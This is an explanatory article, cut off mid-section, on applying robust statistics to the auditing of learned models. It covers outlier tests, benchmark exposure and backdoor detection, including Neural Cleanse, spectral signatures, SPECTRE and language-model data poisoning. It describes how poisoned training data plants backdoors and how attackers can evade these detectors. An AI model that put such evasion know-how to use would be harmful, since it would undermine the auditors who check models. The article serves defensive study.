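# Can robust statistics audit large learned models? Outlier and contamination analysis tested on eight cases

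## What robust statistics assumes and what an audit of a learned model needs

Robust statistics keeps estimates reliable when some of the data is wrong, and identifies the wrong data. It took shape in the 1960s, largely through the work of John Tukey, Peter Huber and Frank Hampel. Its early examples were small tables, such as seismograph readings or the extra hours patients slept after taking a drug, and the typical error was a misplaced decimal point.

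A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a large number of parameters to data. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. These models can go wrong in ways familiar to statisticians. An outsider may plant bad text in the training set, a faulty server may garble some of the answers, or test questions may appear in the training data. In each case, an auditor must find the bad part of a large, mostly good body of data. Whether the tools of robust statistics work for this depends on the assumptions behind them.

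### Huber's contamination model

In 1964 Huber proposed a description of imperfect data that statisticians still start from. Every data point is a draw from the mixture

$$(1-\epsilon)F + \epsilon G$$

where $F$ is the source of interest (say, a normal distribution centred on the true length of a rod) and $G$ is any distribution whatever. The number $\epsilon$ is the contamination fraction, and contamination is the part of the data that comes from $G$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a reading is genuine with probability 95% and could otherwise be anything.

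A data point is contamination if it came from $G$, whether or not it is an outlier. An outlier is a point far from the bulk of the data by some stated measure of distance. A slipped decimal point is usually both, but the model also allows $G$ to produce ordinary-looking values. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, a survey of the subject's first decade, already distinguished clear outliers from "hidden contamination", which he thought was usually undetectable.

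Hampel also collected figures on how much of ordinary data is wrong. A spot check of medical records in one clinic found 8–12% gross errors, and a study of seismogram readings found 5% certain errors and another 2% suspected. He concluded that 5–10% was typical. Far smaller fractions can matter, as Tukey showed by mixing normal data with a few draws from a normal distribution three times as wide and asking when the standard deviation stops being the best measure of spread. By the corrected figure that Hampel gives, fewer than two such draws in a thousand are enough to make the mean absolute deviation a better measure.

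In Huber's model, an adversary may choose $G$ but can only add points, and must do so without seeing the sample. Computer scientists often assume a stronger adversary. In the strong contamination model, as *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes it, the adversary sees the sample first and may then remove good points as well as add bad ones. A server fault is close to Huber's model because it doesn't depend on the data. Someone who poisons a training set by publishing web pages falls between the two models, because they can read what is already on the web but can't delete other people's pages.

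Collecting more data doesn't eliminate the error caused by contamination. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why for normal data. If the centres of two normal distributions differ by a small multiple of $\epsilon$, an adversary can choose a $G$ for each that makes the two mixtures identical. No sample of any size can then distinguish them, so an error proportional to $\epsilon$ always remains. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in the review *High-Dimensional Statistics*, call Huber's model quite pessimistic for this reason. They write that milder assumptions about $G$ give better guarantees in particular settings, but that little is known when the data have many dimensions.

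### How far a bad point can move an estimate

The breakdown point of an estimator is the largest fraction of contamination it can tolerate before bad data can move it arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because changing even one reading in a million can move it by any amount. The median, the middle value of the sorted data, has a breakdown point of about one half. No sensible estimator does better, because past one half the bad data are the majority and could be mistaken for the good data. A trimmed mean drops a fraction $\alpha$ of the readings at each end before averaging, and its breakdown point is $\alpha$.

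The definition is now used in AI evaluation. *RoPoLL* (2026) combines the scores from a panel of language-model judges by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. With five judges, an attacker has to corrupt three to make the error arbitrarily large. The error can still be large with fewer corrupted judges, though. Diakonikolas and Kane show that in $d$ dimensions the geometric median can be wrong by an amount that grows like $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. The three-judge threshold also assumes that the uncorrupted judges are right. If three of the five share a bias, the geometric median will tend to share it too.

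Hampel's influence function describes the opposite end of the scale, the effect of a tiny amount of contamination. Write $T(F)$ for the value of the estimator on the distribution $F$, and $\delta_x$ for a distribution that puts all its weight on the single value $x$. Then

$$IF(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-\epsilon)F + \epsilon\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{\epsilon}.$$

The influence of a point $x$ is the rate at which the estimate changes when $x$ gets slightly more weight. Giving $x$ weight $\epsilon$ changes the mean from $\mu$ to $(1-\epsilon)\mu + \epsilon x$. Subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives an influence of $x - \mu$, which grows without limit as $x$ moves away from $\mu$. For the median of normal data, the influence never exceeds about 1.25 standard deviations, however far away $x$ is. Researchers have since applied the same derivative to neural networks, where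 the estimate is a whole trained model.

A statistician can design an estimator to bound the influence of any single reading. Huber's estimator treats readings near the centre as the mean does, and caps the influence of those further away at a fixed amount.

### Masking on ten readings

Suppose someone measures a rod ten times and gets 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2, 30 and 31. The last two are plainly wrong. The usual check gives each reading a z-score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, and flags anything beyond 2.5 or 3. Here the mean is 14.1 and the standard deviation is about 8.65. The z-scores of 30 and 31 are only 1.84 and 1.95, so the check flags nothing.

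Statisticians call this masking, when outliers inflate the estimated spread so much that they no longer look like outliers. A formal test doesn't help if it relies on the same mean and standard deviation. Grubbs' test compares the largest z-score with a critical value, which is 2.29 for ten readings at the 5% level. The largest z-score in this data set is below that, so the test finds no outliers. The handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, warns about masking. In its example, repeated use of Grubbs' test finds no outliers, while a method that allows for several finds three.

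A z-score in a sample of $n$ readings also cannot exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, a limit that the teaching site Statistics By Jim warns about. For ten readings the limit is 2.85, so a three-standard-deviation rule can never flag any of them. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example of five lengths near 6.3, one of them misrecorded as 63.1. The wrong value has a z-score of 1.79, the maximum for five readings, and recording it as 63 million would have given the same score.

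It would be natural to think that large samples are safe from this. They aren't, if the bad points sit together. Put $m$ of the $n$ readings at one distant spot and the rest at another, and a little algebra gives each distant reading a z-score of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(n-m)(n-1)}{nm}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the right-hand side is 3. If a tenth of a billion data points were all wrong in the same way, a three-standard-deviation rule would miss them however far they were from the rest. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the limit is about 10, so this kind of masking is no longer a concern.

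The remedy is to measure centre and spread with estimators that have a high breakdown point. The median of the ten readings is 10.05. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the readings' distances from 10.05, is 0.15. Normal data have half their points within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by $1/0.6745 = 1.4826$ estimates the standard deviation. This scaled MAD is about 0.22. Dividing each reading's distance from the median by the scaled MAD gives 30 a score of about 90 and 31 a score of about 94, while none of the eight good readings scores above 1.2. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's example, switching to the median and scaled MAD raises the score of 63.1 from 1.79 to 1277.5. Huber's estimator, with its cap at 1.5 scaled MADs, gives a length of 10.08 for the rod.

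A reference sample, which is data that the analyst assumes is normal, also removes masking. The eight good readings have a mean of 10.0 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so a reading of 30 is about 150 standard deviations from their mean. Most audits of learned models use a reference sample. The difficulty is then knowing that the sample is clean.

### Many dimensions

When each data point is a list of numbers, the usual measure of distance is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean of a reference sample in units of that sample's spread in each direction. For a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together, it is

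$$MD(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Suppose two measurements each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the centre, and neither is unusual in either measurement alone. But the Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for (1, 1) and 4.47 for (1, −1), because one measurement is almost never high when the other is low in these data.

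Masking also occurs here if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are estimated from contaminated data. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot body weight against brain weight for 28 animal species, three of them dinosaurs. The dinosaurs stretch the estimated covariance in their own direction, so they end up near the edge of the normal region. A robust substitute, the minimum covariance determinant, searches for the most tightly packed subset of the data and computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. With those estimates, all three dinosaurs stand out. But the method needs more points than dimensions, preferably five times as many, and beyond about 20 dimensions Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend other tools. A language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, have thousands of dimensions at every layer.

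A deeper problem, central to Diakonikolas and Kane's survey, is that in high dimensions nobody can pick out the outliers one by one, even when together they move the mean a long way. Normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1 in each of $d$ dimensions typically lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from their centre, which is 100 for $d = 10{,}000$. Now place 1% of the points 100 units from the centre, all in the same direction. A distance check won't flag them because each is about as far out as a typical point, but together they shift the mean by one standard deviation.

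Efficient algorithms can now estimate the mean with an error that depends on $\epsilon$ and not on the number of dimensions. But an auditor usually wants a correct list of the bad points, and an algorithm can estimate the mean well without producing one.

### What the classical methods take for granted

Most of the data are good. Every breakdown point of one half rests on this, and at Hampel's 5–10% there is room to spare.

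Robust statistics assumes that the good data have a roughly known shape. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* specifies approximately normal data with a single outlier, and the constant 1.4826, used to scale the median absolute deviation, comes from the normal curve. Robust statisticians can weaken this assumption but can't drop it. Diakonikolas and Kane give the example of a distribution that takes a value equal to its mean with probability $\epsilon$. Without contamination, an analyst can find the mean by waiting for a value to repeat. An adversary who can alter a share $\epsilon$ of the sample can remove every copy of that value, and with it all information about the mean. Hampel gave the more ordinary example of average income, where the few enormous values are real and must be counted. He advised taking great care with the tails and "otherwise hope and pray". Text looks much more like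 incomes than rod lengths, because it has so many rare words and odd topics.

Careful authors do not assume that every outlier is an error. Rousseeuw and Hubert write that outliers are "not necessarily 'errors'", and give the example of a cluster of 47 stars in which four giants tilt the ordinary regression line the wrong way although all four are correct observations. Some extreme points, which they call good leverage points, even make a fit more accurate. Still, robust estimators reduce the weight of distant points whatever their origin, and Hampel wrote that the interest lies in "the behaviour of the bulk of the data".

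Robust statistics measures contamination as a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data, and its guarantees are all functions of $\epsilon$. If the number of bad points stays fixed while the data set grows, $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero and an estimate with bounded influence approaches the value it would have without them. This theorem covers averages and related estimators. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also describes a model that can pick up a narrow habit from a handful of examples.

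### The other culture

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) gives the best-known account of the split between machine learning and traditional statistics. It divides statisticians into two cultures. The data-modelling culture, which Breiman guessed included 98% of statisticians, assumes that a particular random process produced the data and checks this assumption with goodness-of-fit tests. The algorithmic culture treats the process as unknown, fits whatever model predicts well, and judges the result on test data held out from fitting.

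His complaint about goodness-of-fit tests also applies to the assumption of a known shape. He simulated a seven-dimensional regression with a controlled amount of nonlinearity and found that standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. He also recalled William Cleveland, one of the founders of residual analysis, admitting that the method could not uncover a bad fit in more than four or five dimensions. The classical assumption is therefore nearly impossible to check in high dimensions, where it is also hard to do without.

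Practitioners in the algorithmic culture let the model fit every point. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the theoretical difference is that the goal in the standard "agnostic" model of learning is to fit all the data, whereas robust estimation aims to fit only the uncorrupted part. A machine learning practitioner will therefore keep a strange example unless there is a reason to remove it, since it may be the only example of something that the model will encounter again, and there is some evidence that rare examples help.

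The two cultures also disagree about what counts as instability. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He also found that removing 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree that predicted almost as well. A robust statistician would say that an estimate has failed if it jumps when 2% of the data are removed. Breiman thought the change mattered for interpreting the tree but hardly at all for prediction. A breakdown point for a learned model therefore has to be defined in terms of the model's behavior, because its parameters can change a lot without harm.

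Testing predictions on held-out data can also miss contamination. If the test data come from the same source as the training data, they may contain the same contamination, and a model then scores better for having learned it. Clean test data won't reveal a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. They won't contain the trigger, so the model's score stays high.

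Two recent essays argue that language models need inferential statistics. Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, argues that these models are statistical, whatever their builders intended, because they depend heavily on their data and produce random output. He also argues that they are black boxes and likely to remain so, because they are too large to derive from first principles and several different designs work about equally well. Researchers therefore have to study them through inputs, outputs and whatever they can measure in between. This is a good case that some statistics is necessary, but it doesn't establish which statistical assumptions still hold for language models.

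In November 2025, Linjun Zhang argued in the *IMS Bulletin*, the magazine of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, that statisticians should be the "auditors" and "calibrators" of the models that industry builds. They would run hypothesis tests on outputs, test whether a given text was in the training data, and report benchmark results with the uncertainty that a clinical trial would require. One of his examples is detecting machine-written text, where the null hypothesis is that the text comes from the distribution of human language. Nobody can write that distribution down. Grubbs could look up a critical value because he assumed the data were normally distributed, but most audits of a learned model have to use a reference sample instead of a known distribution.

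### What an auditor can examine

An auditor has four kinds of data to look at, and Huber's $F$, $G$ and $\epsilon$ mean something different in each.

| Data | One data point | What contamination would be |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A document, an image or a dialogue | Poisoned examples, planted to give the model a hidden behaviour |
| Activations | The internal numbers for one input | Activations from another kind of input, such as one with a trigger in it |
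| Outputs | One answer | Answers from a faulty server |
| Evaluation data | A test question or a user's vote | Votes cast at random or in bad faith |

Training data, activations and outputs also differ in how easily an auditor can get them. Su notes that developers who release a model's parameters almost never disclose what went into its training data, so an outsider can often compute activations for any input but cannot read the training set. Outputs are the easiest to get, but the idea of an outlier is least useful for them because many faults are distributional failures, which appear across the outputs for many inputs and often in no single output. If a model starts using some word three times as often as before, every sentence containing that word may be perfectly good. To detect the change, the auditor has to compare one large collection of outputs with another, because scoring answers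 individually would not reveal it.

### Two things called contamination

In machine learning, "data contamination" usually means that test questions have ended up in a model's training data. "Benchmark exposure" is a clearer name for that, and it keeps "contamination" for Huber's sense of the word. The two differ in almost every respect. An exposed question is typically correct, well written and ordinary among the training data, so no measure of distance would pick it out. Training on it may even make the model better at the subject, but it damages the evaluation, because the score no longer measures how the model does on questions it hasn't seen.

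The assumptions of robust statistics do fit an audit in one case. If a model saw 10% of a benchmark's questions during training, its results on that benchmark are a Huber mixture, where $F$ is the distribution of results on unseen questions, $G$ is the distribution of results on seen ones, and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The contamination is in the evaluation data, even though it comes from exposure in the training data.

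*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) involves both meanings of contamination. It looks for benchmark exposure in models that have gone through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards whole answers. For each mathematics problem, the method generates similar problems, blanks out the key information, and records how the model's activations shift at every layer. It then standardises each measurement with Hampel-era tools, the median and 1.4826 times the MAD of a reference sample of problems the model never trained on, and averages the results into one score. The paper uses the median and MAD because a few extreme contaminated samples could otherwise inflate the reference scale, but a reference sample that is actually clean contains no such samples. The median and MAD are better seen as protection against a reference sample that includes some problems the model did train on,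 or that has long tails of its own.

On one of the three models tested, the score reached an AUROC of 0.80, so it ranks a random training problem above a random unseen one 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 46% of the training problems. The test used only 30 problems of each kind, so 5% of the unseen ones is 1.5 problems. All the unseen problems came from one competition, AIME 2026, while the seen ones came from each model's own training set. Some of the separation may therefore reflect the problems' different sources rather than exposure during training.

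## Two outlier tests on backdoored image classifiers

The most direct application of robust statistics to learned models was work on image classifiers between 2018 and 2021. These networks were small by today's standards, and each sorted pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as ten kinds of object or 43 traffic signs.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described the basic attack in 2017. An attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some training images and labels them all as one target class. A network trained on these images still classifies ordinary images correctly, but puts any image with the trigger in the target class.

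### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) tests a trained model for backdoors using some correctly labelled images, without needing the training data. Getting a model to classify every picture as a stop sign normally requires changing much of each picture, but if the model has a backdoor triggered by a sticker, changing a few pixels is enough. For each class, the test therefore searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to that class.

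The search runs over a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (leave it) to 1 (overwrite it), and a pattern $\Delta$ of colours to write. For a model $f$, images $x$ and a possible target class $y_t$, it minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the model does not choose $y_t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of overwritten pixels. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the change still makes the model choose $y_t$ for more than 99% of clean images.

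This leaves one number per class, which is the kind of data robust statistics was first developed for. Each class's score is the distance of its size from the median, divided by the scaled MAD. The test flags a class if its size is below the median and its score is above 2. Suppose the sizes for ten classes are 12, 52, 58, 61, 64, 66, 69, 73, 78 and 85 pixels. The median is 65 and the scaled MAD is 11.1. The test flags the class at 12 pixels, which scores 4.8. No other class scores above 1.8.

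Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored models, which had from 10 classes (handwritten digits) to 2,622 (faces). The target class scored above 3 in all six, and no class reached 2 in the clean versions. In the backdoored models, the test also flagged classes that were not the target: 23 of the 1,283 classes in one face model, and one class in another. Two of the backdoored models share a clean version, so only five clean models were tested. Although none produced a false alarm, the true rate of false alarms on clean models could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

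Wang and colleagues read a score above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier, but the normal curve doesn't imply that. Even without outliers, about 2.3% of normally distributed points lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. At that rate, a clean model with ten classes would have at least one false flag about one time in five, and one with 1,283 classes would have about 29. The clean models had none, probably because the trigger sizes aren't normally distributed. They can't go below zero, and Wang and colleagues note that their distribution is lopsided. The threshold worked in these experiments, but the theory behind it doesn't explain why.

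The test also needs most classes to be clean, and it can fail well before half are backdoored, even though the MAD has a breakdown point of one half. If the attacker backdoors two more of the ten classes and their trigger sizes drop from 58 and 78 to 14 and 15, all three backdoored classes still score above 3. If a fourth drops from 66 to 10, the scaled MAD jumps to 33 and none of the four scores above 1.4. The breakdown point guarantees only that 40% contamination can't make the MAD arbitrarily large. But a trigger can't be smaller than zero pixels, so the MAD doesn't have to grow much to hide it. In the experiments, the test could detect at most 3 backdoored classes out of 10 for digits, 8 out of 43 for traffic signs and 375 out of 1,283 for faces. When more than 8 traffic sign classes were backdoored, their triggers were still smaller than those of all the clean classes, so a person looking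 at the list could have found them.

The test also misses large triggers. On traffic signs, when the trigger was a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, switching images to the backdoored class required changing about as many pixels as switching them to a clean class. An attacker who knows about the test can choose such a trigger, but people may notice it.

When the test does find a trigger, that trigger can help repair the model. Wang and colleagues pasted the recovered trigger onto a fifth of the images in a small clean training set, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one more pass. The original triggers worked at least 97% of the time before this training and at most 6.7% of the time afterwards. The recovered trigger was sometimes much smaller than the real one and in a different place, but it was close enough for the repair to work. Extra training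 also fixed the wrongly flagged classes and lowered accuracy by less than 1%, so a false alarm does little harm here.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for the poisoned images themselves in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 5,000 in each of ten classes. They marked 250 or 500 images from one class and added them to another, the target class. In some runs, 250 were enough to make the network misclassify over 90% of marked test images. Those 250 images make up about 0.5% of the whole training set but about 5% of the target class, so examining one class at a time makes the contamination fraction roughly ten times larger.

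The method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data and record its features for every image in a class. These are the activations in one of the last layers.
2. Subtract the average feature vector $\bar R$ of the class from each image's feature vector $R(x)$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the centred vectors vary most, which is the top direction of their covariance.
4. Give each image the score $\big((R(x)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared projection on that direction.
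5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images thought possible, and retrain from scratch.

This removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in the main results and left 57 out of 250 in the worst run. Before removal, between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images went to the target class. After retraining, the figure was 2% or less in 14 runs. It was about 8% in the other two, but a network trained only on clean data also put 8% of those images in the wrong class. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

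The algorithm is very good at cleaning data but poor at identifying which images were poisoned. With 250 poisoned images in one class, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 images it discards are clean. It removes just as many when there has been no attack, so it can't be used to tell whether a backdoor exists.

The test needs the network's features. When Tran and colleagues tried it on raw pixels, the poisoned images did not stand out. They argue that training makes the features respond strongly to the trigger because it is a very reliable clue to the label. The length of the feature vectors wasn't enough either, because the lengths for poisoned and clean images overlapped too much.

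### Why the top direction points at the poison

Consider one direction in the space of features. Suppose the clean images have mean 0 and variance 1 along it, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the class is poisoned, with the same variance but mean $\delta$. The mean of the whole class is $\epsilon\delta$. The centre of the clean images is $\epsilon\delta$ away from this, and the centre of the poisoned ones is $(1-\epsilon)\delta$ away. The total variance is therefore

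$$1 + (1-\epsilon)(\epsilon\delta)^2 + \epsilon\big((1-\epsilon)\delta\big)^2 = 1 + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\delta^2.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 10$ standard deviations, the variance rises from 1 to 5.75. If the clean images have a variance of about 1 in every other direction, the top direction runs from the clean images to the poisoned ones. The average score along this direction is 1.25 for clean images and 91.25 for poisoned ones.

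The poisoned images have raised the standard deviation to 2.4, so their ordinary z-score is only about 4. This kind of inflation causes masking, but it doesn't harm the spectral test, which ranks the images instead of measuring them against the inflated spread. The extra variance even helps the test find which direction to look in.

The same formula applies to the earlier example in 10,000 dimensions, where 1% of the points lay 100 units out in one direction. Those points add $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 100^2 = 99$ to the variance in that direction, raising it to 100 times its normal value.

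Tran and colleagues also prove that if neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, the test separates them whenever the squared distance between their means is at least $6\sigma^2/\epsilon$. This distance is about $11\sigma$ at $\epsilon = 0.05$ and more than $24\sigma$ at $\epsilon = 0.01$. The guarantee requires this large separation, but it assumes only a limit on the variance, which is a much weaker assumption than the normality behind Grubbs' test and the constant 1.4826.

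To see whether a varied class would hide the poison, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets and added marked cars. The test removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

### Filtering and robust covariance

The spectral test is a simplified version of an idea from theoretical computer science. In 1997 Huber complained that the methods then proposed for regression could not handle even a medium-sized table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not grow with the number of dimensions, for several standard distributions. Their key observation is that a small fraction of bad points can move the mean a long way only if many of them lie far out in one direction.

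This leads to a filter, which the same group made practical in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017). The filter finds the direction with the most excess variance, estimates how many clean points should lie far out along it, and removes the points beyond the distance where there are more than expected. It repeats this until no direction has excess variance, when the mean of the remaining points is a good estimate of the true mean. Unlike the spectral test, the filter can stop without removing anything. The group found that a naive implementation often removed no outliers on realistic data, so they had to tune the thresholds by experiment.

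The filter can detect excess variance only if the variance of clean data is known. For normally distributed data in $d$ dimensions with a known covariance, the filter needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ points to estimate the mean. Estimating the covariance as well takes about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ points.

Nobody knows the clean covariance of a network's features, and the features don't vary equally in every direction. Suppose the clean images of a class have variance 9 along a direction unrelated to the trigger, perhaps because the animals face different ways. The poison raises the variance along its own direction to only 5.75, so the spectral test scores the images along the unrelated direction instead.

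*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by estimating the clean covariance robustly, with the 2017 algorithm, and then whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that clean images have variance 1 in every direction. In the example, whitening reduces the variance of 9 to 1 and leaves the variance of 5.75 unchanged, so the poison now stands out. The estimate has to be robust because the ordinary covariance includes the poison, and whitening with it would reduce the 5.75 to 1 as well.

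SPECTRE then scores each whitened vector $h$ by

$$\tau = \frac{h^T Q\, h}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\| - 1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened data and $\|\tilde\Sigma\|$ is its largest variance in any direction. With $\alpha = 0$ the score depends only on the length of the vector, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the squared projection on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which gives most weight to the directions with the most excess variance without relying on just one.

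The comparison used CIFAR-10, with pictures of trucks labeled "deer". In the three-pixel version of the attack, each poisoned image carries one of three marks, so each mark adds less variance along its own direction. The test images carry all three marks. The table shows the share of marked test images that the retrained network still classified as deer.

| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
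|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 poisoned images | 94% | 0.4% | 0% |
| One pixel, 250 | 89% | 88% | 0.1% |
| One pixel, 125 | 63% | 83% | 0% |
| Three pixels, 500 | 99% | 97% | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the spectral test removed clean deer and left the marked trucks, which raised the poisoned share of the training data. SPECTRE found 124 of the 125 in the same setting, and much of its advantage comes from robust estimation. The count fell to 51 when the researchers whitened the data with the ordinary covariance instead of a robust estimate, and to zero when they did not whiten it.

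Tran and colleagues used the spectral test to remove all or nearly all of 250 poisoned images in most of their runs, but Hayase and colleagues saw it fail at 250. The two studies used different triggers and classes, and either difference could change the distance $\delta$ or the natural variance that competes with it. This makes it hard to state the minimum number of poisoned images that the test can find.

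The theory doesn't guarantee SPECTRE's success. The covariance theorem assumes that clean data are normal and that there are about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ points. The features have 4,096 dimensions, so at $\epsilon = 0.05$ the theorem requires nearly seven billion images, before constants and logarithms, and each class has only 5,000. Hayase and colleagues first reduce the features to at most about 100 dimensions, but even 20 dimensions would require 160,000 images. The number of dimensions also strongly affects the results. With the number fixed at 20, the method removed 77% of the poison on average but none in the worst case. They therefore choose the number that gives the highest average score. This rule has no proof, but it removed 98% on average and 87% at worst.

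### Where the separation disappears

All these versions need the poisoned images to have unusual features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) tested the spectral method on poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. Each target class had 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the test could remove 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs of classes, and found 55 and 8 in the other two.

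Removing 135 images at random would have caught 15 on average, so in nine of the ten pairs the test did worse than chance. The contamination fraction was 11%, higher than in most of the experiments where the test had worked, but the clean and poisoned features were too close together. If $\delta$ is only one standard deviation, this much poison raises the variance from 1 to 1.1, an increase that natural variation easily exceeds. Tran and colleagues' explanation also requires training to strengthen the trigger's signal in the features, which could not happen here because these networks kept their earlier features and retrained only the last layer.

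SPECTRE also had mixed results in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which tested it on an attack against compressed training sets. It separated the poison on one image dataset but not on two others.

Researchers have since applied the spectral test to models that write and summarise computer code. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data for models that describe what a Python function does. Using three kinds of trigger at each rate gave them nine attacks, and they tried 28 settings of the defence against each. By their count, the usual settings were not the best against six of the nine attacks, although they completely stopped one of those six. With one trigger at 5% poisoning, the backdoor still worked every time after a defence with the usual settings, but only 4% of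 the time after one with the best settings. With the same trigger at 10%, it worked 99% of the time even after a defence with the best settings.

No number of top directions was best at every poison rate. At 1% poison, using at least ten reduced the attack's average success rate to 11%, compared with 98% for one to three. This fits the variance formula, since a smaller $\epsilon$ adds less variance and the poison drops below the top few directions. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but by less than the margin of error. A defender usually doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned, so they can't tell which setting to use.

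Le and colleagues also checked whether recall, the share of the poisoned examples that the test removes, predicts how well the retrained model is protected. Researchers often report recall because it doesn't require retraining. Across all settings, its rank correlation with actual protection was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement, and at 5% and 10% poison it was about zero. The share of the remaining data that was clean had a much higher correlation, 0.76. Recall misleads because protection depends on how much poison is left. Removing 90% of the poison from a data set that is 10% poisoned leaves about 1%, and without a defence 1% was enough for every attack to succeed every time. The amount left matters even more for large language models, where a small fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough for an attack to succeed.

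### Poison or an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that treating backdoors as outliers is a mistake. They pasted hats on some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the labels correct. A cat in a hat is a plausible picture, but the trained model became more likely to classify other things as cats when the picture included a hat. Similar effects can occur without any change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, and adding antlers pushes CIFAR-10 models towards "deer".

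The cats in hats are what Hampel called hidden contamination. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, and spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume that clean and poisoned examples separate in the features. These assumptions are reasonable for a careless attacker, but an attacker who knows the test can violate them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls the training can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect.

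Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. An attacker can't easily violate this assumption without weakening the backdoor. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a better backdoor. But measuring strength directly takes a lot of compute. To illustrate the measure for a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data.

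## A fixed number of poisoned documents in language-model training

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 250 marked images, about 0.5% of the training set, were enough to create a backdoor. Language models train on far more data. Earlier studies of poisoned training text assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens of planted text, and attacks would get harder as training sets grew.

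In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. They found that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

### Seventy-two training runs

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

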